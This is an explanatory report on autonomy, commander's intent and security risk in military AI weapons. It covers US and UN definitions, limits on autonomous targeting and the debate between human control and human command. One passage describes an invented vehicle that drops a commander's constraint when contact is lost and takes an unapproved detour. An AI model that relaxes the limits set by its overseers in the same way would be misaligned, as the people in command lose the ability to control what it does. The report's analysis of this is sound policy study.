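# Autonomy, human intent and security risk in military AI systems

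## What autonomy, intent and security risk mean in military AI

Military artificial intelligence is software that performs or assists with tasks in war that used to need human perception and judgement. Some of it sorts intelligence or plans supplies. Some recognises vehicles in drone video and recommends which to strike. A few weapons use software to select and attack a target after a crew has launched them. Such weapons existed before the current AI boom. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in Just Security, a law and policy forum.

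*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most of these drones still depend on a radio link to a pilot, and a single strike can occupy three to six people. Jamming can cut the link, and crews are expensive and exposed, so armies have reason to hand more of the work to software. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the latest American step, a memo issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

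Writers agree that military AI systems can kill the wrong people but disagree about the cause. Some blame the machine's freedom of action, while others blame a gap between what a commander meant and what the machine does, an enemy who tampers with it, or the people who give the orders. Much of the disagreement comes from using the words autonomy, intent and security to mean different things.

### Autonomy as a property of functions

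An attack requires finding an object, identifying it, selecting it as a target and engaging it, which means applying force to it. Soldiers call these steps the kill chain, and a machine can perform any one of them without performing the others. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn against the common mistake of treating a whole system as autonomous when only some of its functions are. They ask anyone who uses the term to specify which functions the system performs on its own, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice. A drone that navigates without satellite signals but waits for a pilot's command to dive is autonomous in navigation but not in engagement.

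An autonomous weapon is defined by its ability to select and engage targets on its own. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's policy on the subject, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), describes it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains how such weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radar emissions, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. A match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set the weapon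 off, or exactly when and where.

A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The ICRC's definition covers landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons, and ship-defense guns that shoot down missiles at close range, when used in certain modes. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US definitions are based on the operator's role in targeting rather than the sophistication of the technology, and states have not agreed on an international definition.

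Loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area and dive on a target, differ widely in how much they do without an operator, so the name is a poor guide to a weapon's autonomy. Operators of earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. Anduril's Altius can run an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any operator. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" immediately after stating that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Both statements may be defensible under some reading, but a list of the functions a drone performs without an operator is more informative than either.

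### Weapons and decision support

A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends while a human formally decides. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems, which add models that recognise tanks or soldiers in live sensor feeds, search intercepted messages and write briefings. The software can then rank courses of action or nominate targets. The ICRC excludes these systems from its definition of autonomous weapons, but its *Frequently asked questions* lists them among the military uses of AI that pose significant risks, partly because people rely too much on the outputs. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough independent checking.

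In principle, software is decision support if a person decides whether to act on its recommendation to strike, and part of an autonomous weapon if its output releases the weapon directly. CSIS thinks the usual view of this boundary is already out of date because people assume the weapon is the drone itself. It argues that software that chooses targets and directs drones to them without an operator is also a weapon system and should fall under the directive. This proposal usefully classifies software by what it does, but it also means that changing a setting could turn the same program from decision support into a weapon.

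### The river crossing

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A brigade has 20 loitering munitions and a program that combines drone video, radar and scouts' reports to nominate targets for them. The commander's order is to stop armoured vehicles from crossing a river for six hours, while sparing ambulances and civilian traffic. The enemy is jamming the area, so the radio link to the munitions drops out for unpredictable periods.

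The case is deliberately difficult. Some military ambulances are armoured vehicles, so a profile based on hull shape will match them. Civilians use the same crossing. Each of the 20 munitions can strike only once, which allows an average of one strike every 18 minutes over six hours, so it matters whether the first vehicle to cross is a tank or a scout car. While the link holds and an officer approves each vehicle, the program is decision support. If the link drops, the munitions must either hold off or select vehicles themselves. If they select vehicles themselves, they are autonomous weapons under both definitions above.

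### Whose intent

"Intent" has at least five meanings in this field. A government's intent is its political aim, such as holding a river without widening a war.

The commander's intent is narrower and more formal, a short statement of an operation's purpose, its method and the end state it should produce. Marine Corps University's training module *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent* explains that it guides subordinates "in the absence of specific orders". The Marine manual *Warfighting*, as quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, allows them "to depart from the original plan when the unforeseen occurs", provided they stay in line with their superiors' aims. This is the basis of mission command, in which leaders state the purpose and leave the details to their subordinates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that mission command depends on mutual trust and a thorough grasp of the intent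 at every level. The intent matters most when communications fail, and the Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that the worse communications are likely to be, the greater the commander's duty to state it clearly. At the river, the intent might be to keep enemy armour off the near bank until reinforcements arrive. A human lieutenant who saw the tanks turn back would know to save the remaining munitions, and the doctrine assumes subordinates who can make that kind of judgement.

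A third kind of intent is the operator's intention in a single attack, meaning what the person launching the weapon wants to hit. Just Security describes a case similar to the river crossing, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The operator meant to hit that formation, but it is unclear whether the operator also meant to hit any lone tank found nearby, and better image recognition would not settle the question. The Pentagon relies on this kind of intention when it defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend as targets. This wording is hard to apply when the two disagree, as when an operator deliberately strikes a truck that the commander wanted to spare.

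Lawyers use "intent" to mean a state of mind. A court trying an officer for a war crime will normally ask what the officer knew and intended. Intent can also decide whether the person under attack was a lawful target, even when a sensor would record the same movements either way. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a base for private gain keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts.

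The last kind of intent is what an enemy infers. Opposing officers who see 20 drones circling over a river crossing have to guess whether the drones are there for local defence or to begin an offensive, and they will act on that guess, whatever the other government actually intends.

Some familiar claims don't specify which of these meanings they use. Annett and Giordano write that present systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent". They cite two book chapters from 2020 and no test, which is weak support for a claim about a technology that has changed so much since. The larger problem is that "intent" here could mean what a commander conveys in a written order or what a soldier conveys by raising his hands. A system's success at interpreting written orders would be poor evidence that it could interpret a soldier's gestures.

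### Kinds of security risk

An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when recognition software mistakes an armoured ambulance for a troop carrier and a munition hits it. In an attack on the system, an enemy causes the malfunction by jamming the link, faking position signals, setting out decoys or corrupting the software before delivery. In misuse, the system may work perfectly, but the people who control it, whether or not they have the right to, use it for a harmful purpose. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Panellists at a Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement workshop (2022) said that autonomous weapons might escalate a conflict too quickly for humans to intervene.

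Official definitions tend to group accidents with attacks. The Department of Defense counts any loss of intended function as a "failure", with causes including human error, coding mistakes, spoofing, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also covers both "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks" with the term "AI incident response". This grouping makes sense for a crew that has to get a system working again, since the cause may be unknown and the first steps similar. It is less helpful for estimating the danger in advance. Trials can yield an accident rate for the conditions that the testers tried, but an enemy looks for conditions they did not try, and the rate is then of little use. The ICRC concludes that hacking, spoofing and deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than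 in peacetime.

These definitions do not cover misuse. If a commander ordered the munitions to hit ambulances and they did, the attack would be a war crime, but under the directive it would be neither a failure nor an unintended engagement. Real events can also fall into more than one category. For example, jamming might send a munition off course and across a border, where a third state mistakes the crash for an attack.

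### Steering a system and correcting it

NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in American national security, orders an update of Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term.

Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". If munitions consistently tell tanks from lorries on clear days at the test range, they are reliable under those conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions, such as smoke over the water or a tank under a tarpaulin. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective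 action as needed.

Steerability is how closely a system's behaviour matches human intent, and controllability is what people can do when it doesn't. A system can have one without the other. Munitions whose software follows the commander's order closely, but which nobody can reach for six hours, are steerable but barely controllable. A simple drone with a solid radio link and a dependable abort button is controllable but not steerable, because a pilot can stop it but no statement of purpose can shape its behaviour. The more jamming limits what people can correct during the six hours, the more they have to get right before launch, including any rule that makes a munition break off by itself.

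The definition of steerability refers to "a given set of objectives" without specifying who gives them or whether they are good, so a highly steerable system would carry out a criminal order as reliably as a lawful one. The White House separately demands lawful use.

### Views of what drives the risk

*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an article from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, complains that engineers talk of alignment and emergent behaviour while diplomats talk of norms and accountability, and that the two groups rarely use each other's terms. Diplomats have spent years on "meaningful human control", a demand that still has no agreed definition. The main views are easier to compare in common terms, though they overlap and many analysts hold more than one.

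| What drives the risk | The view in one line |
|---|---|
| How much people delegate | Danger grows with each step of the kill chain that runs without a person, above all selecting and engaging. |
| Mismatch with intent | Harm comes from behaviour that departs from what the commander meant, at any level of autonomy. |
| Enemy interference | A system that works in trials becomes dangerous once an opponent sets out to deceive, jam or capture it. |
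| Weak human checking | People approve outputs that they lack the time or knowledge to judge, so their approval protects no one. |
| Misread signals | Another state takes a machine's action for a deliberate decision and responds to that. |
| Harmful orders | An obedient system is as dangerous as the people who command it. |
| Missing responsibility | When nobody has to answer for the outcome, nobody has enough reason to prevent a bad one. |

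## Deciding which functions the machine performs alone

A practical way to start judging a military system is to list the steps between detecting an object and striking it, and to mark who performs each one. The list has to begin well before launch, because people settle much of what a weapon will hit by then. The law professor Aurel Sari describes NATO's targeting process in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, West Point. Political leaders decide which kinds of target may be attacked. Staff then locate particular objects, test the intelligence about them and check that each one is a lawful military objective. They rank the approved targets by priority, and just before firing, a crew has to confirm that the object in front of it is the approved one. When a target appears unexpectedly, crews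 apply the same criteria in a compressed sequence.

Sari argues from this that no weapon, however autonomous, identifies or selects targets entirely by itself. People decide which category of object to attack, build the profile that the sensors will look for, and set how close a match must be. Recording only that the machine "selects the target" therefore leaves out much of what a reviewer needs to know. The table below divides the work into smaller steps for four kinds of system.

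| Function | Homing missile | Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | Radar-hunting drone | Target-nominating software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what kind of object to attack | People | People | People | People |
| Find candidates | Crew, using sensors | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Choose the object to hit | Crew | Machine | Machine | Officer, from the machine's list |
| Aim or steer the weapon | Machine | Machine | Machine | A separate weapon |
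| Call off the strike | Often nobody after launch | Crew | Machine, if the radar goes silent | Officer, by refusing |

### The Pentagon's categories

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, classifies systems mainly by whether an operator or the machine selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may find, track and prioritise candidates, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It still counts as autonomous because it can fire without anyone's consent. The Congressional Research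 Service matches these categories to popular phrases: human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons and "on the loop" for supervised weapons.

The directive's glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The definition excludes general classes and particular models, so an officer who orders strikes on any T-72 tank leaves the selection to the machine, while one who orders a strike on the formation by the bridge has selected the target.

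A homing missile that locks on to a chosen ship before launch is clearly semi-autonomous. Other missiles switch on their seekers only in flight and home in on what they detect. The Pentagon also counts these as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximise the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in the "acquisition basket", the area the seeker covers when it switches on. The category therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile. If a crew fired the same missile towards a stretch of coast hoping it would find a ship, nobody would have selected the ship, and the missile would meet the test for an autonomous weapon.

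A ship's close-in gun has little time to stop a missile. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. In automatic mode, the gun selects incoming missiles and fires on them while the crew watches, ready to override it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Pentagon exempts such a weapon from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need if it defends crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and targets objects rather than people.

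The radar-hunting drone in the table is Israel's Harpy. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. The drone circles, compares the transmissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone breaks off its attack. Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Under the glossary, it is more clearly autonomous when used this way, because its library describes types of radar rather than a specific target group.

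Target-nominating software is the hardest of the four to classify. The directive applies only to weapon systems, which seems to exclude a program that only produces a list of targets for an officer. But the Pentagon includes "cuing potential targets to operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Whether the directive covers the program therefore depends on whether one counts it as part of the weapon it serves.

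The definitions also overlap. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only what an operator chose. Anduril's Altius drone seems to fit both, because it can run a whole mission alone but reportedly waits for an operator's decision. The directive's review rules partly address this by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons took a stricter view in September 2026, saying that the group's description depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The chair also said that the group had declined to adopt wording about a system's purpose or primary function. On that reading, the Altius would stay in the category even under a standing order to wait for approval.

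Outsiders often cannot tell what a weapon can do or which mode its crew used. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. After a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's use in Libya without a data link, some analysts concluded that it had been choosing targets alone, which STM disputes. A reviewer with access to the software can find out more, but needs the list of functions for every mode it contains, including modes the unit does not plan to use.

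### Whether the software is the weapon

The White House's June 2026 order to update the directive set off a dispute about what its definition should cover. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS distinguish two levels of autonomy. The first is software on a single drone that navigates, recognises objects and steers. The second is software above the drones, which they call the orchestration layer. It merges intelligence feeds, keeps drones out of each other's way and assigns them tasks. They expect this layer eventually to choose targets and weapons without a person. A drone that flies to a target chosen elsewhere has not selected the target itself, so a reviewer who examines only the drone will miss the decision to strike.

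Bondar and Mande would therefore define an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator", whether the agent runs inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They also urge US forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from its use in combat.

Their definition would cover coordinating software that can pick targets and send drones at them, but not software that can only make suggestions to an officer. However, they add that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader. An intelligence program that puts a convoy in the wrong place on a map can lead to a kill, and so can a program that schedules tanker aircraft, though neither selects nor engages anything. The narrower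 definition is more useful because the broader one would require the Pentagon to review a large part of its software as weaponry, leaving reviewers less time for the programs that do choose targets.

The Just Security article recommends that the Pentagon keep its categories and explain how they apply, especially how narrowly a specific target group must be defined. It tentatively suggests that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, although the glossary already excludes general classes. It is harder to decide how to treat a specific group that changes over time, such as a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The article also raises the question of how the Pentagon would classify "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI that plans and carries out actions in several steps. It accepts that autonomy may eventually belong to a network of platforms rather than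 a single weapon, but it does not propose a definition for that case. An update that clarified only target groups would leave the status of coordinating software unclear.

At the river crossing, the two proposals agree as long as an officer has to approve each vehicle, because a person is selecting the targets. If tanks then arrive faster than the officer can check them, the officer might set the program to assign munitions by itself over a working link. The munitions would then fail the test for semi-autonomous weapons because no operator selected their targets, even though each munition attacks only the target it is assigned. The current wording already covers this arrangement if the Pentagon treats the program and the munitions together as one weapon system. Under the CSIS definition, the program would be an autonomous weapon by itself. If another brigade later connected the same program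 to its artillery, the CSIS label would still apply, whereas under the current wording someone would have to notice that the brigade had created a new weapon system.

Just Security's question comes up if the officer approves a column of eight vehicles, the link then fails, and the column splits up among trees with other armour nearby. The CSIS definition doesn't help, because nobody doubts that the munition is a weapon. In the UN talks, the chair distinguished between a group that the attackers have determined themselves and a class of objects within which the system chooses. In another UN transcript, one delegation argued that it matters who determines the target, rather than exactly when that decision takes effect. Both points suggest that the officer's choice can still hold after the link is lost, but only if the munitions can distinguish those eight vehicles from the rest. They are attacking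 the officer's group if they have tracked each vehicle continuously, but if they have lost track and are searching for anything with a turret, they are choosing within a class, regardless of what the officer approved.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, suggests a way to cover the software without calling every agent a weapon. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator. In the river example, this covers the program and its 20 munitions together, but not the tanker schedule. If the Pentagon used similar wording and also stated when a target group lapses, it would meet most of both complaints. It would still have to decide what counts as "functionally integrated" when one program serves many units.

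### Limits on what the machine may do alone

Commanders can let a machine select targets while still limiting what it does. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) recommend offsetting the unpredictability of autonomous weapons by combining controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on the environment, and human supervision. In their view, the law requires users to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and able to limit them.

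A limit on the type of target works best when the sensor detects something closely tied to the object's military role. An air-defence radar can be detected by its signal, and few civilian objects transmit a similar one. Appearance is a weaker sign. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, learns what types of target look like and compares them with its camera images. According to the Lieber Institute article, these visual features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. At the river, the brigade could restrict the munitions to tracked vehicles with gun turrets. That would exclude lorries and most armoured ambulances from attack, but it would also let troop carriers without turrets cross unharmed.

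Limits on area and duration reduce the number of objects the weapon encounters. The brigade could confine the munitions to the crossing and its approach on the far bank, and let them select targets for only ten minutes after their last contact with the officer, while the scouts' latest report is still fresh. But if an outage lasts longer than that, the munitions can no longer fire, and an enemy who learns of the rule will jam for more than ten minutes.

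A cap on the number of strikes limits how often the system can repeat a mistake, though it does not make the first mistake less likely. Repetition is a risk because software tends to make the same error about every similar object. If the munitions mistook a convoy of 15 armoured ambulances for troop carriers, they could hit all 15, whereas a cap of two strikes per outage would let 13 get through.

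Commanders can also restrict the weapon to areas without civilians, or keep civilians away while it operates. The brigade might close the crossing and send civilian traffic to another bridge, if there is one. Some drivers won't know about the closure, and people fleeing the fighting may come anyway.

States have since endorsed many of the same limits, mostly without binding themselves. In its 2023 report, the UN expert group said that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft added limits on the number of engagements and a defined perimeter, again using "should". A United Nations transcript shows that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In wider talks that ended on 21 November, states agreed to negotiate further,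 aiming for regulation by 2028, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Directive 3000.09 already requires US forces' weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get operator input.

Lawyers disagree about how much these limits can achieve. The ICRC holds that before activating a weapon, users must satisfy themselves that every strike it might make would be lawful, and it proposes strict limits to make this realistic. The Lieber Institute article objects that the law requires attackers to verify the particular object they strike, which nobody can do until the weapon has found it. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show whether the object detected is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.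 So designers must have the weapon hand the decision back to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever a strike might harm civilians or their property. Sari accepts that each option has a drawback: handing back the decision slows the attack, current systems cannot make the harder judgements, and a weapon that often breaks off is less useful. The objection is strongest in places like the river, where lawful and unlawful targets look alike. It is weaker on a stretch of sea that the user knows to be empty of civilian ships, where a judgement before launch is almost enough.

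### Whether more autonomy means more risk

There is good reason to expect danger to grow with autonomy. Boulanin and colleagues explain that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision to use force and its consequences, making them harder to predict. But the US government argued in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification, tracking and selection of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Each argument may be right about some weapons, but neither provides a way to compare two particular missions.

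A rough calculation helps. The expected number of strikes on the wrong object is

N × p × (1 − s)

where N is the number of non-targets the weapon examines, p is the chance that it mistakes any one of them for a target, and s is the share of those mistakes that a supervisor stops. Now compare a weapon that selects targets alone over open sea for ten minutes with a supervised one that watches a town for a day. The figures are invented, and they give the supervised weapon the better software.

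| | Autonomous, open sea, ten minutes | Supervised, town, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Non-targets examined (N) | 0.2 (one civilian vessel every five missions) | 2,000 vehicles |
| Chance of mistaking each one (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Mistakes the supervisor stops (s) | 0% | 95% |
| Expected wrong strikes | 0.01 | 1 |

The unsupervised weapon at sea is five times as likely as the supervised weapon in the town to be wrong about any given object, but it makes a hundredth as many wrong strikes because it encounters far fewer things that it could hit by mistake. The supervisor would have to stop 99.95 percent of the town weapon's mistakes for the two weapons to make the same number of wrong strikes.

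The two missions differ in place and duration as well as supervision, so comparing them does not show that autonomy is harmless. Removing only the supervisor in the town would raise wrong strikes from 1 to 20. Adding an equally good supervisor at sea would cut wrong strikes there from 0.01 to 0.0005. Autonomy multiplies the risk by 20 in both places, but the number of non-targets differs by a factor of 10,000. A rule based only on the level of autonomy would forbid the safer mission and allow the more dangerous one.

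The ranking also depends on who is at sea. Suppose a wrong strike in the town kills four people in a car, which makes four expected deaths for the day. If the vessel at sea is a fishing boat with a crew of five, the expected toll is 0.05. But if the weapon is searching across a ferry route and a hit would kill 500 passengers, the expected toll is five, and the mission at sea is worse. Because the formula gives averages, it also doesn't show how wrong strikes are spread across days. A flaw that makes the software misread every white van could cause no wrong strikes on most days and a dozen on one, and a cap on strikes would limit the damage on the bad day.

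The same arithmetic applies to the river. Suppose that 30 civilian vehicles an hour use the crossing, the software mistakes 1 percent of them for targets, and an officer with a working link stops 95 percent of those mistakes. With supervision for all six hours, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.09. If the link is down for two of those hours and the munitions select targets alone during that time, the number rises to 0.66. Closing the road so that only one civilian vehicle in ten arrives reduces it to 0.066, slightly lower than with full supervision and the road open. Full supervision with the road closed would reduce it to 0.009, but the jamming makes that impossible.

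## Choosing between human control and human command

A brigade that lets its munitions select targets while the radio link is down has to decide what part the officer plays in those strikes. One approach is for the officer to control the weapon. In the strictest versions, the officer follows each attack and can stop it, which requires a link that survives jamming. Another approach is for the officer to command the weapon much as a captain commands a lieutenant, by giving it a purpose and some limits and leaving the rest to the software. Engineers then have to build software that still behaves acceptably when nobody can reach it.

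### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper about the UK's policy on autonomous weapons. By May 2014 it was a major theme of UN talks on the subject. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) identified three worries behind the phrase. The first is that nobody may be accountable if a weapon malfunctions and hits targets that no human chose. The second is that some decisions, such as weighing civilian deaths against military gain, are moral judgements that people arguably ought to make themselves. The third is that a faulty autonomous weapon could strike many wrong targets.

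Horowitz and Scharre show what the word "meaningful" rules out with the example of a person in a room who has to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person does not know what it will hit or why. An approval step therefore gives a person control only if they have enough information to make a judgement.

Campaigners and analysts disagreed about how much information a commander needs. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that nobody has had such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds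 to decide and relies entirely on sensors. Horowitz and Scharre's own standard requires informed, conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon operated by trained people, but not the ability to abort after launch.

Launching a munition that searches for its targets is only partly like throwing a rock, which lands within seconds and roughly where the thrower aimed it. A munition that searches a river bank for an hour can come across vehicles that were nowhere near when the officer launched it. The ability to abort matters more as the search gets longer and wider.

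Most later definitions include that power. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes four common elements from two earlier reviews. Operators need training and clear information from the system. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Engineers have to test the system until its behaviour is predictable and reliable. An accountability framework has to cover the system's whole life, from design to disposal.

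People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" also disagree about what it adds to the law. Some treat it as a design principle that helps armies comply with existing rules. Others treat it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon without it would be illegal even if every strike complied with the rest of the law of war. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain in that case. Supporters of a separate requirement need an answer, and the most plausible one is that a person should bear moral responsibility for each killing.

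### How the UN wording changed

Negotiators in the UN expert group have since dropped the phrase. Wood (2026), in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, suggests that some states had come to see it as too political. The July 2024 draft referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" (Article 36, *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text*, 2024). By November 2024 the wording was "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and Digital Watch lists a proposed ban on weapons that operate without such control and judgement.

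The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 reversed the order of the terms, putting judgement first in "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states "should" ensure this partly by placing weapons under a responsible chain of command, and by making sure that people can deactivate the weapons in time or that the weapons can neutralise themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the choice of term as less important than the substance. It objects that the draft had no clear ban on weapons that lack such control, and that negotiators had deleted a line requiring the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable".

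The term "context-appropriate" left open whether a person can exercise control before the weapon has found its target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the group's chair put that question to states. Delegates gave conflicting answers in 2026, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", because an air-defence crew may have only seconds. Canada said control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that such language would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". The ICRC said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to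 control the weapon directly.

The group's final report refers to "control and human judgment". Israel had supported this word order because the older one invited readers to assume continuous human control. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human, and Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Turkey then stated, in another United Nations transcript, that the final wording does not require constant direct control. So, on at least some states' reading, the text allows a weapon to operate out of contact if people have judged its effects beforehand. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a November conference ended without a treaty mandate, so the wording binds nobody for now. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the same month, still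 uses the old phrase, urging states to preserve "meaningful human control".

### The case for command

Mission command, the practice of leading by intent, goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army. Hepworth and colleagues divide it into four tasks: establishing the intent, settling roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. They propose extending mission command to machines, which they call "meaningful human command". A machine would act on its own within a commander's intent, and could split its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

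Hepworth and colleagues' most practical objection to control is that an operator who has to watch and intervene needs a constant radio link, and control lapses whenever the enemy jams it. This is a serious objection to control in the strict sense they use, a supervisory relationship with direct oversight and intervention, and much of their argument depends on that definition. The objection is weaker against other versions of control, because Horowitz and Scharre never required a link after launch, and neither does the ICRC's idea of control over effects.

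They also argue that waiting for a person cancels the speed that makes autonomy attractive. That is true of missile defence, but Horowitz and Scharre had already allowed for this case. They counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire by themselves, and regarded the crews as in control because they set the rules of engagement, activate the system and can turn it off. The argument is weaker at the river crossing. With an average of 18 minutes per strike, the officer loses little time to approvals unless a whole column arrives at once.

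A deeper objection is that the control model treats delegation as a defect. If close control is the ideal, every function that people hand to a machine looks like a loss that some safeguard has to offset. Armies, by contrast, expect commanders to delegate to lieutenants and hold the commanders responsible for how they do it. A reviewer who adopts the command model would ask whether the commander chose a suitable machine, gave it a clear purpose and set sensible limits, which are useful questions under any model. But much of the appeal of comparing machines to lieutenants comes from the fact that armies train lieutenants for years, try them out on smaller tasks and can court-martial them.

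Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an invented mission. Enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away from a badly wounded soldier, so a commander orders a driverless ground vehicle to carry the casualty to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the middle one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report if its exposure rises above set limits, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 percent, which is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without an answer, and the commander approves once contact returns.

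The order literally required only a message, and the vehicle tried to send one. But Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as originally unapproved, and say that the loss of contact required the vehicle to relax constraints that might stop it achieving the mission. This seems sensible on a medical run, since the soldier could die while the vehicle waited at the tree. But a weapon that relaxed a constraint could strike something the commander had put out of bounds. The GGE on LAWS draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. A weapon that relaxed its constraints as the vehicle did would probably not meet that requirement.

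### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Military writers developed mission command for people. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA), the security analyst Robert Bunker examined how well its principles fit armed robots. According to AUSA, Bunker started from the premise that machines lack morals and emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Hepworth and colleagues reproduce and revise Bunker's ratings.

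| Principle of mission command | Can a machine meet it? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

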